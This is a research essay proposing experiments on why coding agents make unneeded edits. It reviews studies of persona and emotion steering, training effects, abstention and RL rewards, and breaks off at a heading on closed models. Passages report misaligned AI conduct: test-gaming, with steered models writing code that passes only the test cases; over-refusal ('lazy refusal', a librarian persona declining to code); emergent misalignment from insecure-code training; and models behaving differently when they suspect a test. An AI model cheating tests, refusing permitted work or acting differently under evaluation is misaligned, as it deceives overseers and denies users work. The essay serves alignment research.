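For a coding agent, whether it commits before or after seeing the evidence matters more than where in the text it commits. An experimenter could give an agent a stale bug report, stop it before and after it sees a test showing that the bug is gone, and each time force it to choose between editing, leaving the code alone and checking further. If the agent prefers to edit before it sees the test result and to leave the code alone afterward, its early preference was only a reasonable first guess. If it prefers to edit both times, the evidence had too little effect,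 which could be due to eagerness or to literal obedience to the bug report.

If the agent is impatient, a longer stated wait for the test results should make it choose editing over further checks, on live bugs as well as stale ones. The experimenter should also watch for later reversals, because even when the grid model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference changed at least once more about 9% of the time.

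### Finding a direction for the persona

To trace how a character leads to an action, researchers need a direction for the character as well as one for the action. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, each of which represents a single trait, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers start from a written description of the trait, collect two contrasting groups of activations, and subtract one group's average from the other's. They can then track how strongly the trait appears, or add or subtract the vector to steer it.

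In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers computed a vector for each role by averaging the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on that role. They then looked for the main ways those vectors differed.

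In all three models, the characters varied most along a range from fantastical ones, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The default Assistant was close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to give themselves human names and life stories, and stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

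Some of these results are mild evidence against the idea that models represent the Assistant as a hasty character. The traits whose vectors were most similar to the default Assistant included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma and "patient" for Llama, while "impulsive" was among the least similar for Qwen. However, the vectors came from answers to questions, and a character who answers patiently may still edit too readily.

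The models also stayed close to the Assistant throughout coding conversations, but drifted away when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. So if a persona explains unneeded edits, it is more likely the Assistant than another character that takes over during coding. None of the three models was a reasoning model or a leading commercial one, so today's coding agents may differ.

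### Holding the persona fixed

If a character prompt reduces edits by changing the persona, then preventing the change in persona should remove most of the reduction. This is a mediation test. The experimenter first measures m, the average amount of the persona direction in the activations under a neutral system message. The experimenter then gives the model the hesitant character, but resets that amount to m at every token:

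new activation = old activation + (m − old activation · v) × v

Here v is the persona direction, scaled to length 1, and the dot product measures how much of it the activation contains. The reset has to cover every token because otherwise the model can recover the character from earlier text. The table gives invented edit rates for stale bug reports.

| System message | No change to activations | Persona direction held fixed | Acting direction held fixed |
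|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Hesitant character | 15% | 27% | 29% |
| Instruction to hold back | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Holding the persona direction fixed removes 12 of the 16 points by which the character lowers the edit rate. It also removes 15 of the 16 points for a plain instruction that describes no character, so the supposed persona direction must contain something more general, such as caution. To support the persona explanation, the character's edit rate would have to rise with the direction fixed while the instruction's stayed near 15%. The last column can't separate the explanations, because a character and an instruction must both eventually affect the choice to act.

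The experimenter should also run the test in reverse, keeping the neutral message but setting the persona direction to its value under the hesitant character. If the character affects the edit rate through this direction, the rate should fall.

Lu and colleagues did something close to this with a method called activation capping, which raises the model's activation along the Assistant direction whenever it falls below a set level. They tested it on prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Much of the effect of those prompts therefore seems to depend on moving the model away from the Assistant, but the researchers tested for harmful replies, not for whether the model acts or stops.

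In one conversation, the capped Qwen still played a corrupt information broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives. The Assistant direction may therefore encode harmlessness as well as identity. It also measures only how far a character is from the Assistant. Angels and demons were about equally far away, yet the demons gave more harmful answers. A test of hesitant and hasty characters would need a direction that separates them. Even with one direction held fixed, other parts of the character could still affect the edits.

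### Desperation without desperate words

Emotion directions are closer to the everyday idea of an impatient agent. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used the activations to build a direction for each one. They then steered the model with these directions on seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The right response was to report that the tests couldn't be passed honestly, but the model could also cheat, such as by writing code that worked only for the test cases.

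As the researchers moved from suppressing the "desperate" direction to strengthening it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70%. The "calm" direction had the opposite effect, lowering the rate from about 65% to 10%. Cheating on an impossible test differs from editing working code, but in both cases the agent makes a change when it should report that no change is right.

The "desperate" direction also became more active in a coding session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. This is only one session, but it suggests a test for something like impatience. An experimenter could vary the remaining token budget stated in the text, check whether the direction becomes more active as the budget shrinks, and then hold its activity fixed to see whether any extra edits disappear.

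Steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating with no sign of emotion in the text, while steering away from "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts. Tone is therefore a poor guide to whether such a direction is affecting the agent's actions. A direction named "eager" might do the reverse, adding exclamation marks and offers of help without adding any edits. To separate tone from action, an experimenter could build the direction from cheerful replies that edit, flat replies that edit, cheerful replies that stop and flat replies that stop.

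### Damage and shared directions

Steering can also change behaviour by damaging the model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy kept the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Okcu and colleagues changed the grid model's preferred move in up to 29% of cases just by skipping part of one layer. A steered agent that edits less may have lost some of its ability to edit, so steering tests need the same check for malformed commands as temperature sweeps do.

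A random direction of the same size is another useful control. When Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction, even though they could predict how settled the model's preference was from activations at the same place. By contrast, a single sentence of text asserting that the second-choice move was correct changed the preference in at least 62% of cases, even when the model was already nearly certain. Okcu and colleagues steered at most 12 tokens, which may be why their steering had much less effect than that of Esakkiraja and colleagues, who steered the whole reply.

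*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion steering changed behaviour even in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore try out these controls with little compute, although the paper also reports that the emotion directions in small models differ in kind from those in leading models.

Even a clean direction for acting may not separate a trait from a persona. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used nearly the same emotion directions for the Assistant, the user and characters in stories. If every character also shares a direction for acting, it could be a tendency of the model that shows through whichever character it plays, or a mechanism that each character uses to a different degree. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to measure how active the direction is as the character changes.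 Its activity should stay high for hesitant and hasty characters alike if eagerness is a trait, but rise and fall with the character's hastiness if eagerness comes from the persona.

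## Training the tendency up or down and seeing what else changes

Steering affects a model only while the added direction is in place, whereas training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses for every task. An experimenter can therefore train a model to stop or ask in one narrow kind of task, then test what else has changed.

### What should change along with the edits

Suppose an agent learns in training to leave the code alone when a bug report is stale. It should then make fewer edits in response to new stale reports whatever the training changed, so the useful evidence comes from its other behaviour.

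| What the training changed | Unneeded actions in other kinds of task | Tone, confidence and deference | Needed actions and long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | Fewer | Shift to match the new character | Mostly kept |
| A general readiness to act | Fewer | Little change | Some needed actions lost |
| A habit for one kind of task | Little change | Little change | Kept |
| The chance of ending a turn | Fewer | Little change | Cut short |

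The first row is hard to test without deciding in advance which character the training implies, because an agent that leaves code alone could be careful or lazy. If the training makes it careful, it should run more checks before it replies, and if lazy, fewer. The training replies also need a neutral style, because a model trained on hesitant-sounding replies will sound hesitant just from copying them.

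The experiment also works in reverse. Marks and colleagues mention that developers could train assistants always to express eagerness to help. An experimenter could train an assistant this way using only conversations without tools, then measure its edits on stale and live bug reports. If unneeded edits increased, that would link the eager tone to the unneeded action, as the persona explanation predicts.

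### When the implied character matters

Models trained on insecure code tend to express harmful wishes, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would give the replies in the training data. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely to be malicious.

Researchers can largely prevent this by changing the training prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, a method called inoculation prompting. Training on the same code then no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying.

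The same method could test action bias. Two copies of a model would train on sessions in which the agent finds the bug gone, reports this and stops. The sessions would be identical except that one copy's prompts would include an instruction to change nothing if the bug was gone. Stopping under that instruction implies only obedience. Stopping without it implies a cautious character, so the copy trained without the instruction should become more cautious in other tasks too.

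A learned habit could produce part of this result, because the instructed copy may just have learned to stop when it sees the instruction. But a habit wouldn't explain why the two copies differed in confidence or deference, so the experimenter should measure those too.

### Tying two behaviours together

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, linked unrelated behaviours. They first trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 invented documents about a fictional character with two behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Another, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. A third, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees.

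The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours, such as the duck-like explanations. The other behaviour appeared in 23 to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. It appeared in no responses when a model had gone through only one of the two training stages. A model could therefore have such a link without showing it in its behaviour.

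The link was fairly specific. When the second stage trained Qwen3.5-9B on a similar but different behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry, the untrained behaviour appeared in at most 10% of responses, compared with 49 to 93% after the matching training. For Acaciawl, though, the model may have learned this specificity directly from the documents, because the instructions for writing them stated that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

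System prompts that asked for the first behaviour without mentioning the second still produced the second in 45 to 56% of responses. The same prompts never produced it in a model that had not been trained on the documents. Persona tests of action bias likewise look for changes in behaviour that the prompt does not mention.

These results fit the persona explanation, but another experiment complicates it. The researchers added documents about a new character who shares one behaviour with the first. In Ducky's case, the new character discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training only on the duck-like style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses, although no document described a character who had that style and recommended whisky. The model may have merged the two characters, or it may have learned a chain of associations between behaviours, with no character involved.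 Tone and action may therefore change together without a character being the cause.

An experimenter could couple action bias to something harmless in the same way. The documents would describe an assistant who uses sailing metaphors and leaves working code alone, and the second stage would train only the metaphors. If unneeded edits then fell more than they did with documents about an assistant who uses the metaphors but lacks the restraint, that would show that a coupling can affect action bias. It would not show whether ordinary assistants became eager that way. Hahm and colleagues measured only what models said, using ten questions for each behaviour, so they did not show that a coupling changes what an agent does with tools.

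### A habit that transfers to similar tasks

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller repairs. They planted bugs in working programs, so they knew the smallest possible fix. They measured excess editing as the share of the code a model changed minus the share that the smallest fix would change.

Supervised fine-tuning on the smallest fixes worked well only on familiar kinds of bug. The model fixed 93.2% of the kinds it had trained on but 45.8% of new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded working repairs and penalised excess edits carried over to new bugs much better. That model fixed 80.2% of familiar kinds and 78.2% of new ones, with almost the same low level of excess editing on both, and its general coding score stayed at about 33%. On real bugs in Java,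 which was not in the training data, its excess editing score fell from 0.114 before training to 0.060 after.

This is good evidence only that restraint in editing can transfer to other repairs. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the model also became more hesitant in conversation or took fewer actions outside coding, so the result fits a narrow habit and a change of character equally well. Every task also contained a real bug, so the training taught the model how much to change but not how to decide whether to change anything.

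### Training models to ask or abstain

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, such as when a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, but the models never asked for it afterwards.

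The next stage was reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o playing the user. One reward was for the accuracy of the final answer. Another was for asking useful questions, measured by how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer in a fixed copy of the model. A third added 0.3 points when the model asked for clarification of an ambiguous question, and subtracted 0.3 when it failed to do so or asked for clarification of a clear question.

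The table shows the results for the model with seven billion parameters. d' and c are calculated from the published rates, with an immediate answer counted as the action.

| Rewards used | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.45 | −1.59 |
| Answer and usefulness | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.85 | −1.37 |
| Answer and when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.68 | −0.13 |
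| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 | 0.25 |

Rewarding the model for judging when to ask made it much less likely to answer immediately and much better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. But only about 16% of the questions in this benchmark are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of its clarifying questions would be about clear ones.

We can be less certain that the gain carried over to new data. Li and colleagues report that their method transfers between datasets, but they retrained the model for each one. On two sets of general-knowledge questions it had never seen, the trained model asked for clarification 5.6% and 9.4% of the time. Li and colleagues see this as restraint, and it does rule out constant asking. But the paper does not report which questions were ambiguous, so the model may also have failed to ask when it should have.

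Some attempts at clarification failed because the model wrote a question and then made up the user's answer instead of ending its turn. When the model was trained without the reward for when to ask, about twice as many attempts failed, either in this way or because the model only restated the request. *SpeakRL* (2025) gives clarifying questions their own special tokens, which makes them easy to count. A model trained this way should also be tested in a harness without those tokens, in case the habit depends on the format.

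Training models to abstain has often made them refuse too much or too little. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that search agents trained on examples of refusal refused only about 10 to 13% of questions. When reinforcement learning from scratch included unanswerable questions, refusals reached 52.2% in one setting, which the paper calls "lazy refusal". Agents trained on supervised examples before reinforcement learning kept answering unanswerable questions.

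*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A shift in the criterion for answering could produce this result without any improvement in judgement. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its initial supervised training, so that neither answering nor abstaining would become the default.

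There is some evidence that failing to abstain is partly a failure to stop. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded for efficient reasoning were better at abstaining when a task was underspecified. If the link is real, the same reward should also shorten work on tasks that need more of it. Over-editing seems to depend less on stopping. When Goel and colleagues tested stopping coding agents early, the share of code that was needed rose only from 70% to 71%.

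### The same sessions at each stage of training

Another experiment would compare versions of one model saved at different stages of training. The base model has only had pre-training, the instruction-tuned model has also learned from example conversations, and the reinforcement-trained model has then learned from rewards. All three would continue the same sessions from the point where the agent should stop.

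The prompt layout must be the same for all three models, but a base model may never have learned the chat template or its end-of-turn token. The experimenter can instead use plain labels, such as "Human" and "Assistant", and count a model as stopping when it begins the user's next line. The experimenter should also run the two later models with their usual template, in case the plain labels change their behaviour.

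If the base model already edits too readily, rewards for finished tasks cannot be the original cause. But the tendency may still depend on a character, because a base model that continues a transcript labelled "Assistant" is already playing one when it predicts what an assistant would do next. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers in 2021 got a rudimentary assistant from a base model by showing it fourteen conversations with a helpful one. They also note that pre-training text can contain the words of earlier AI assistants, whose habits a base model might copy. Relabelling the assistant as a human engineer would show how much of the tendency depends on the character.

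A bias that first appears after instruction tuning probably comes from the example conversations, in which the assistant may nearly always do what the user asks. If the bias is strong with the usual template and weak with plain labels, training may have tied it to the format, or the template may bring out the Assistant character more strongly. A bias that first appears after reinforcement learning suggests that the rewards caused it. Comparing training stages shows only when the bias arose, so the experimenter still needs the broader tests to find out what changed.

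The models also differ in ability, so the experimenter should report d' and c at each stage.

Some evidence from other behaviours suggests that training stages can push in different directions. Cheung and colleagues found that chatbot training seems to have moved Llama 3.1's moral advice towards inaction. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning made models answer more maths problems that had no answer. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable taught the models to recognise many such cases with little loss of accuracy, but raising this to 50% could reduce accuracy on ordinary problems.

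### Do rewards for patches cause action bias?

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that action bias comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that need a change, but they did not train a model to test this. The mechanism is plausible because the reward in this kind of training usually depends on hidden tests, and an empty patch always fails them if every task has an unfixed bug.

A common method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several attempts at each task and compares them:

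advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. On a live bug, an empty patch can never have a positive advantage. As *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward.

Adding stale bug reports alone would therefore not correct the bias. The tests already pass on a stale report, so an empty patch and a harmless but needless edit get the same reward. The reward has to penalise the edit. Even then, if an agent leaves the code alone in only 2% of attempts, about 85% of groups of eight will contain no empty patch, and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

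Developers can also discourage inaction on purpose. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a model to edit the software around an agent. On five benchmarks, but not on its two coding benchmarks, it subtracts 0.05 from the reward when the model explicitly declines to make an edit, to encourage the model to try more edits. Varying the size of this small penalty would be a simple way to test how such penalties affect readiness to act.

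When Zhu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct repairs, its excess editing on new kinds of bug was 0.189, compared with 0.050 when they also penalised excess edits. Rewards can therefore strongly affect the size of an edit. The result is consistent with the claim that rewarding correctness causes over-editing, but does not establish it, because it shows only that a penalty reduces over-editing.

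Goel and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, tended to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation between the share of tasks solved and the share of code that was needed was −0.59. They found no such relationship on SWE-bench Verified. Even the DeepSWE result is weak evidence about the effect of rewards, because the models differ in much besides their reinforcement learning.

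A direct test would start three copies of one instruction-tuned model and give them equal amounts of reinforcement learning in the same harness.

| Copy | Training tasks | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Live bugs only | A patch that passes the tests |
| B | Half live bugs, half stale reports | A passing patch on live bugs, no code change on stale reports |
| C | Questions about the same code | A correct answer, with no patch to write |

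The experimenter would measure edits on new stale and live reports before, during and after training. If patch rewards cause action bias, copy A should edit more stale reports than it did before training, with a lower c and little change in d', while copies B and C should not. If C also edits more, reinforcement learning in general may be responsible. If A's rate doesn't change but B's falls, B's rewards can reduce the bias even though patch rewards did not create it at this stage.

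To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 45%, the experimenter needs about 370 stale reports for each copy. The experimenter should also repeat each training run several times, because two runs with the same rewards can produce different models.

Researchers should then test copy A on tasks other than coding. If it also starts sending emails nobody requested and sounds more confident, the patch rewards have probably changed its character. If it edits more only in the harness where it was trained, it has learned a narrow habit.

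## Combining the tests in one experiment

Separate experiments on tasks, characters, formats and sampling are hard to compare because they use different models and scoring methods. A single experiment that varies character, format and sampling across one set of tasks would show how large each effect is relative to the others.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that can serve as a template. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on twelve programming tasks under four system messages, with five runs of each combination. One message was neutral, two described engineers, and one described a research librarian named Linnea without mentioning code. As Linnea, Opus said it was not a programmer, or something similar, in 55 of 60 replies. It wrote no code in 12 of the 60, although every task asked for a complete block of code. Its average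 share of tests passed fell from 92% to 67%. With the same message, GPT-5.5 wrote the code almost as well as before.

So a character can stop one model from acting and hardly affect another. But because all the tasks needed action, the study did not measure action bias. Salomon and colleagues also decided how to count the disclaimers only after reading the replies.

### A feasible design

The experiment below uses four open-weight models, so the experimenter can control the sampling and read the models' output probabilities. It has 400 pairs of tasks, 100 each from bug reports, questions about code, spreadsheets and email. In each pair, one version of the task needs an action and the other does not. A fifth model writes each session up to the point where the assistant must decide whether to act, and the model under test writes only what comes next, so none of the four continues its own work.

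| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Need | Action needed; action not needed |
| System message | Neutral text; facts mixed from many lives; hesitant character; hasty character; plain instruction to hold back |
| Turn format | The template's own markers for tool calls; the same commands as plain text |
| Temperature | 0.5; 1; 1.5 |
| End-of-turn logit | Unchanged; raised by 1 |

Running every combination on every task would take a lot of compute. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which crossed personas with temperature and two kinds of prompt format, needed 1,968 passes through its question set for each model. Here each task appears with every system message in both formats, but with only one of the six combinations of temperature and logit. The combinations rotate across the tasks. The total is 400 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 32,000 short continuations.

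The character profiles should follow the earlier rules for persona tests. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) fixed its labels before collecting any data. It generated 16 personas, one for each combination of two age bands and three either-or traits, such as patient or impulsive, and labelled each persona from its traits.

The two control messages guard against different mistakes. The one with mixed facts shows how a biography of any kind affects the edit rate. The one with neutral text is closer to ordinary use, but it can't be assumed to have no effect of its own. Trhlik and colleagues found that models reasoned in their most hedged language when the prompt set no particular writing task.

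### The logistic model

A logistic model treats the log-odds of acting as a sum of effects. For this design it is

log-odds of acting = (1/T) × [model + kind + model × kind + n × need + p × character + i × instruction + f × format − s × shift + task] + h × (1 − 1/T)

Need is +½ when the task needs an action and −½ when it does not. Character is −½ for a hesitant character, +½ for a hasty one and 0 otherwise. Format is −½ for one format and +½ for the other. Instruction and shift are 1 when present and 0 when absent. The task term allows some tasks to provoke more action than others. The coefficients n, p, i, f, s and h can differ between models. The model term can take one value under the control messages and another when the model plays a character.

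Dividing by T accounts for temperature's effect on any two-way choice, and the last term measures any further effect. If there are three equally likely ways to begin an action and one way to stop, h is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. It is zero when there are as many ways to begin an action as to stop.

| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model | Does one model act more readily than the others? |
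| Model × kind | Does the order of the models change with the kind of task? |
| Model, when playing a character | Do the models still differ when they play the same character? |
| n | Can the model tell when action is needed? |
| p | Does the character change the readiness to act? |
| i | Can a plain instruction lower the rate? |
| f | Does the layout matter when the meaning stays the same? |
| s | Does acting depend on how readily the turn ends? |
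| h | Does temperature do more than rescale the choice? |

When the model can only choose between acting and ending the turn, the coefficient s is 1 by arithmetic, so it can't show what made the model eager.

The analyst should add two interactions. Character × need shows whether a character changes the model's judgement as well as its readiness, and character × format shows whether the character has a larger effect in one format than in another.

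### Four invented data sets

The figures in this table are invented. They give the percentage of cases in which models X and Y act when no action is needed, at T = 1 with the end-of-turn logit unchanged.

| Condition | Set 1: X, Y | Set 2: X, Y | Set 3: X, Y | Set 4: X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, first format | 40, 20 | 40, 20 | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
| Hesitant character | 38, 19 | 12, 11 | 38, 19 | 25, 11 |
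| Hasty character | 42, 21 | 60, 58 | 42, 21 | 57, 33 |
| Neutral text, second format | 41, 21 | 41, 21 | 14, 13 | 24, 11 |

Suppose that in all four sets X also leads by 62% to 38% on a second kind of task, and mixed facts have the same effect as neutral text. Since all four sets then show a steady lead across tasks, that lead cannot be used to tell the explanations apart.

Set 1 favours the trait explanation. Under neutral text, the log-odds are −0.41 for X and −1.39 for Y. This gap of 0.98 stays about the same in every row. For X, the character coefficient p is only 0.17.

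In set 2, p is about 2.4 for both models, and the gap between them falls to 0.1 or less when they play the same character. X and Y therefore seem to differ because their default characters differ, which supports the persona explanation. If n is 3, X acts in 93% of the cases that need it under neutral text but in only 73% as the hesitant character, so the character makes X more reluctant to act without improving its judgement.

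Set 3 favours a turn-format artifact, because the characters hardly matter and the gap between the models nearly disappears in the second format. A decoding artifact would instead show up when the temperature changes. If there were one way to act and one way to stop, rescaling alone would take X from 40% at T = 1 to 31% at T = 0.5. With three equally likely ways to act, it would fall to 13%.

In set 4, the character and the format both matter, and X still acts more than Y in every row, so a single label for this result would be misleading.

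### What each result leaves open

| Result | Explanation favoured | Remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The models keep their order and their gaps in every condition | Trait | The profiles failed to displace the Assistant character |
| The gap closes when models play the same character | Persona | The models treat the profile as an instruction |
| Mixed facts lower the rate as much as the hesitant character | None | Any added biography has this effect |
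| The rate follows the format, and n stays the same | Turn-format artifact | The new format weakens the Assistant character |
| h differs clearly from zero | Decoding artifact | Temperature changed the reasoning before the choice |
| Raising the end-of-turn logit removes mostly unneeded actions | The model stops too rarely, for any of the three reasons | The needed actions were too near 100% to fall much |
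| n is close to zero | Inability to judge need | The model can judge but does not use its judgement |
| No change lowers the rate, including the instruction | None | The rate is stuck near 0 or 100% |

### The scale trap

Suppose a model's chance of acting is

p = sigmoid((a + b × persona)/T)

with a = −1, b = 1, and persona equal to 1 for a hasty character and 0 for neutral text. At T = 1, the character raises the rate from 27% to 50%, or 23 points. At T = 0.5, it raises the rate from 12% to 50%, or 38 points. An analyst might conclude that the character and the temperature jointly cause the extra edits. Yet a and b have not changed, and neither have the model's preferences. An interaction in percentages is therefore no evidence of a joint cause.

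Switching to log-odds does not solve the problem, because the effect is then 1 at T = 1 and 2 at T = 0.5. The two effects are equal only when each is multiplied by T, which is why the model above divides by T.

Psychologists have known about a version of this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability matters only for what it reflects about some underlying process, so conclusions depend on how the two are related. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give a simulated example in which mentoring lowers the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The effect on on-site staff is about four times as large in percentage points but less than half as large in log-odds. They advise researchers to state their scale and, where several are defensible,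 to report the results on each. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that a poor choice of model can also produce spurious interactions.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that the interactions no change of scale can remove are those whose lines cross on a graph. For example, if a hesitant character lowered the edit rate from 40% to 25% in one format but raised it from 24% to 35% in the other, no rescaling could make the two effects equal.

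This rule is useful for characters and formats, but it fails for temperature. With b = 2 in the formula above, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces the neutral rate from 27% to 12% and raises the hasty rate from 73% to 88%. The lines cross even though the preferences are again the same. The rule requires one scale for all conditions, but temperature stretches the scale by a different amount in each.

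### How many cases

For a comparison of two rates, the number of independent cases in each arm (each group being compared) is roughly

cases per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing rates of 35% and 45% takes about 370 tasks per arm. Using the same tasks in both arms can reduce this number, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends doing so when comparing models. If the outcomes in the two arms correlate at 0.5 across tasks, about 190 tasks are enough.

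Estimating an interaction takes a larger sample than estimating a main effect. The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that how much larger depends on the interaction's size.

| Effect in first format | Effect in second format | Total cases to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | About 740, as for the average effect |
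| 15 points | 5 points | About 3,000 |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | About 12,000 |

In the last row, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Estimates of the interaction that reach significance will on average be more than three times its true size.

With 400 tasks in each combination of character and format, the design above could reliably detect an interaction of about 14 points in one model, or a somewhat smaller one if the combinations share the same tasks. It could not determine whether small interactions exist.

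Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because an easy task tends to be easy every time. The design effect is the factor by which repetition inflates the number of runs needed:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 370 runs on 37 tasks give about as much information as 67 independent cases. Matching 370 independent cases would take about 2,040 runs on 204 tasks.

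The design effect varies widely in practice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of 36 coding tasks 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 paired runs for a model were equivalent to about 38 to 195 independent runs. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that three small models gave effectively the same response each time they received an identical prompt. In that case, extra runs add almost no information.

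Ignoring this can reverse a conclusion. In the standard analysis of the librarian study, the personas' effect on correctness differed between the two models, with a p-value of about 0.00000004. When Salomon and colleagues treated the twelve tasks as the independent units, the p-value rose to 0.116, which is not significant. The difference in reply length was much more robust to this change.

The same problem limits claims about AI models in general, because each model then counts as one case. *GYROval* (2026) reports that tests on panels of 11 to 20 models have a false positive rate of 8 to 12%, instead of the nominal 5%. With four models, the experiment can support conclusions only about those four.

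### Floors, judges and recognised tests

Rates near 0 or 100% leave little room for any effect. The tests in the librarian study were so easy that both models passed more than 90% of them with a neutral prompt, so no persona could have shown much improvement. Two of Lim and Neo's scenarios had the same problem. An experimenter can use a pilot to find tasks with middling rates but should discard the pilot runs, because some of those tasks will have had middling rates by luck, and their rates will change when the models run them again.

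Scoring errors make real effects look smaller. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of unneeded actions but also flags 10% of the cases without one. True rates of 35% and 45% then appear as 38% and 46%, and detecting the difference takes about 590 cases per arm instead of 370.

Errors that differ between arms are worse, because they can create a false effect. For example, a judge may mistake a cautious tone for restraint. If its rate of false reports falls to 5% for the hesitant character and rises to 15% for neutral text, a true rate of 40% in both arms will appear as 39% and 45%. A program that compares the files before and after the run avoids this. If a judge is unavoidable, it should not see the system message, and people should check a sample from every arm.

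The definition of an action also has to be exact. Lim and Neo attribute the disagreements over "why" questions to the human checker misreading their rule. They also used DeepSeek V4 Flash as both the judge and the simulated user, and it comes from the same family as one of the models they tested.

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual. In 5 of Lim and Neo's 900 audits, the model seemed unsure whether the situation was real. In one of these, Kimi K3 suggested that the locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism". One of 100 real sessions showed the same doubt, so the audits looked no more suspicious than ordinary work. But the scan could detect only doubts that a model had put into words.

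A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a particular problem for persona tests. A coding agent rarely receives a manuscript restorer's life story, so the model might suspect a test. If it then edits less, the experimenter could mistake its wariness of the test for the restorer's. Mixed facts are about as odd, so if oddity is the cause, they should lower the rate just as much. The experimenter can also ask the model, in a separate copy of each session, how likely the session is to be a test, then compare the answers across arms. Dropping sessions in which the model suspects a test could bias the comparison, so the experimenter should report the results both with and without them.

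### Predictions in advance

With this many terms, some will differ from zero by chance. The experimenter should therefore publish the predictions, the exclusions and the main analysis before the first run. Salomon and colleagues adopted strict rules after earlier attempts went wrong. One attempt had run six models instead of the planned two, and during a test their software had proposed made-up data that matched the result they expected. In the final study, the software would not start until someone had signed the plan. They still changed their main measure of length afterwards, but they could report the change openly because the plan was on record.

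The trait explanation mostly predicts little change, which a non-significant result does not show. The plan should therefore state how small an effect counts as negligible. With 400 separate tasks per arm and rates near 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between arms extends about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero could support the claim that a character changes the rate by less than 10 points, but not by less than 5.

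### Closed models

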